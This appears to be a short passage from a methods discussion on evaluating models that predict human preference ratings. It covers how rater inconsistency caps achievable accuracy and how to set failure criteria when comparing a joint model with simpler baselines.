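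People's inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. If raters agree with their own earlier choices 68% of the time, as in the three-day repeat, even a model with complete information about everyone's usual tastes would correctly predict only 68% to 80% of individual choices. The figure is 80% if all comparisons are equally uncertain, and 68% if raters choose at random in nearly two thirds of comparisons and always make the same choice in the rest. Researchers should therefore compare each score with that of the model trained on complete ratings, not with 100%.

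The company should also decide in advance what would count as failure. If the joint model performed best under the third and fourth rules but worse than the naive model under the fifth, a developer would need to know how people's reactions vary before using the joint model. A small compulsory survey could measure this, and the test should then include a simpler method that uses the same survey to adjust each behaviour's average score.
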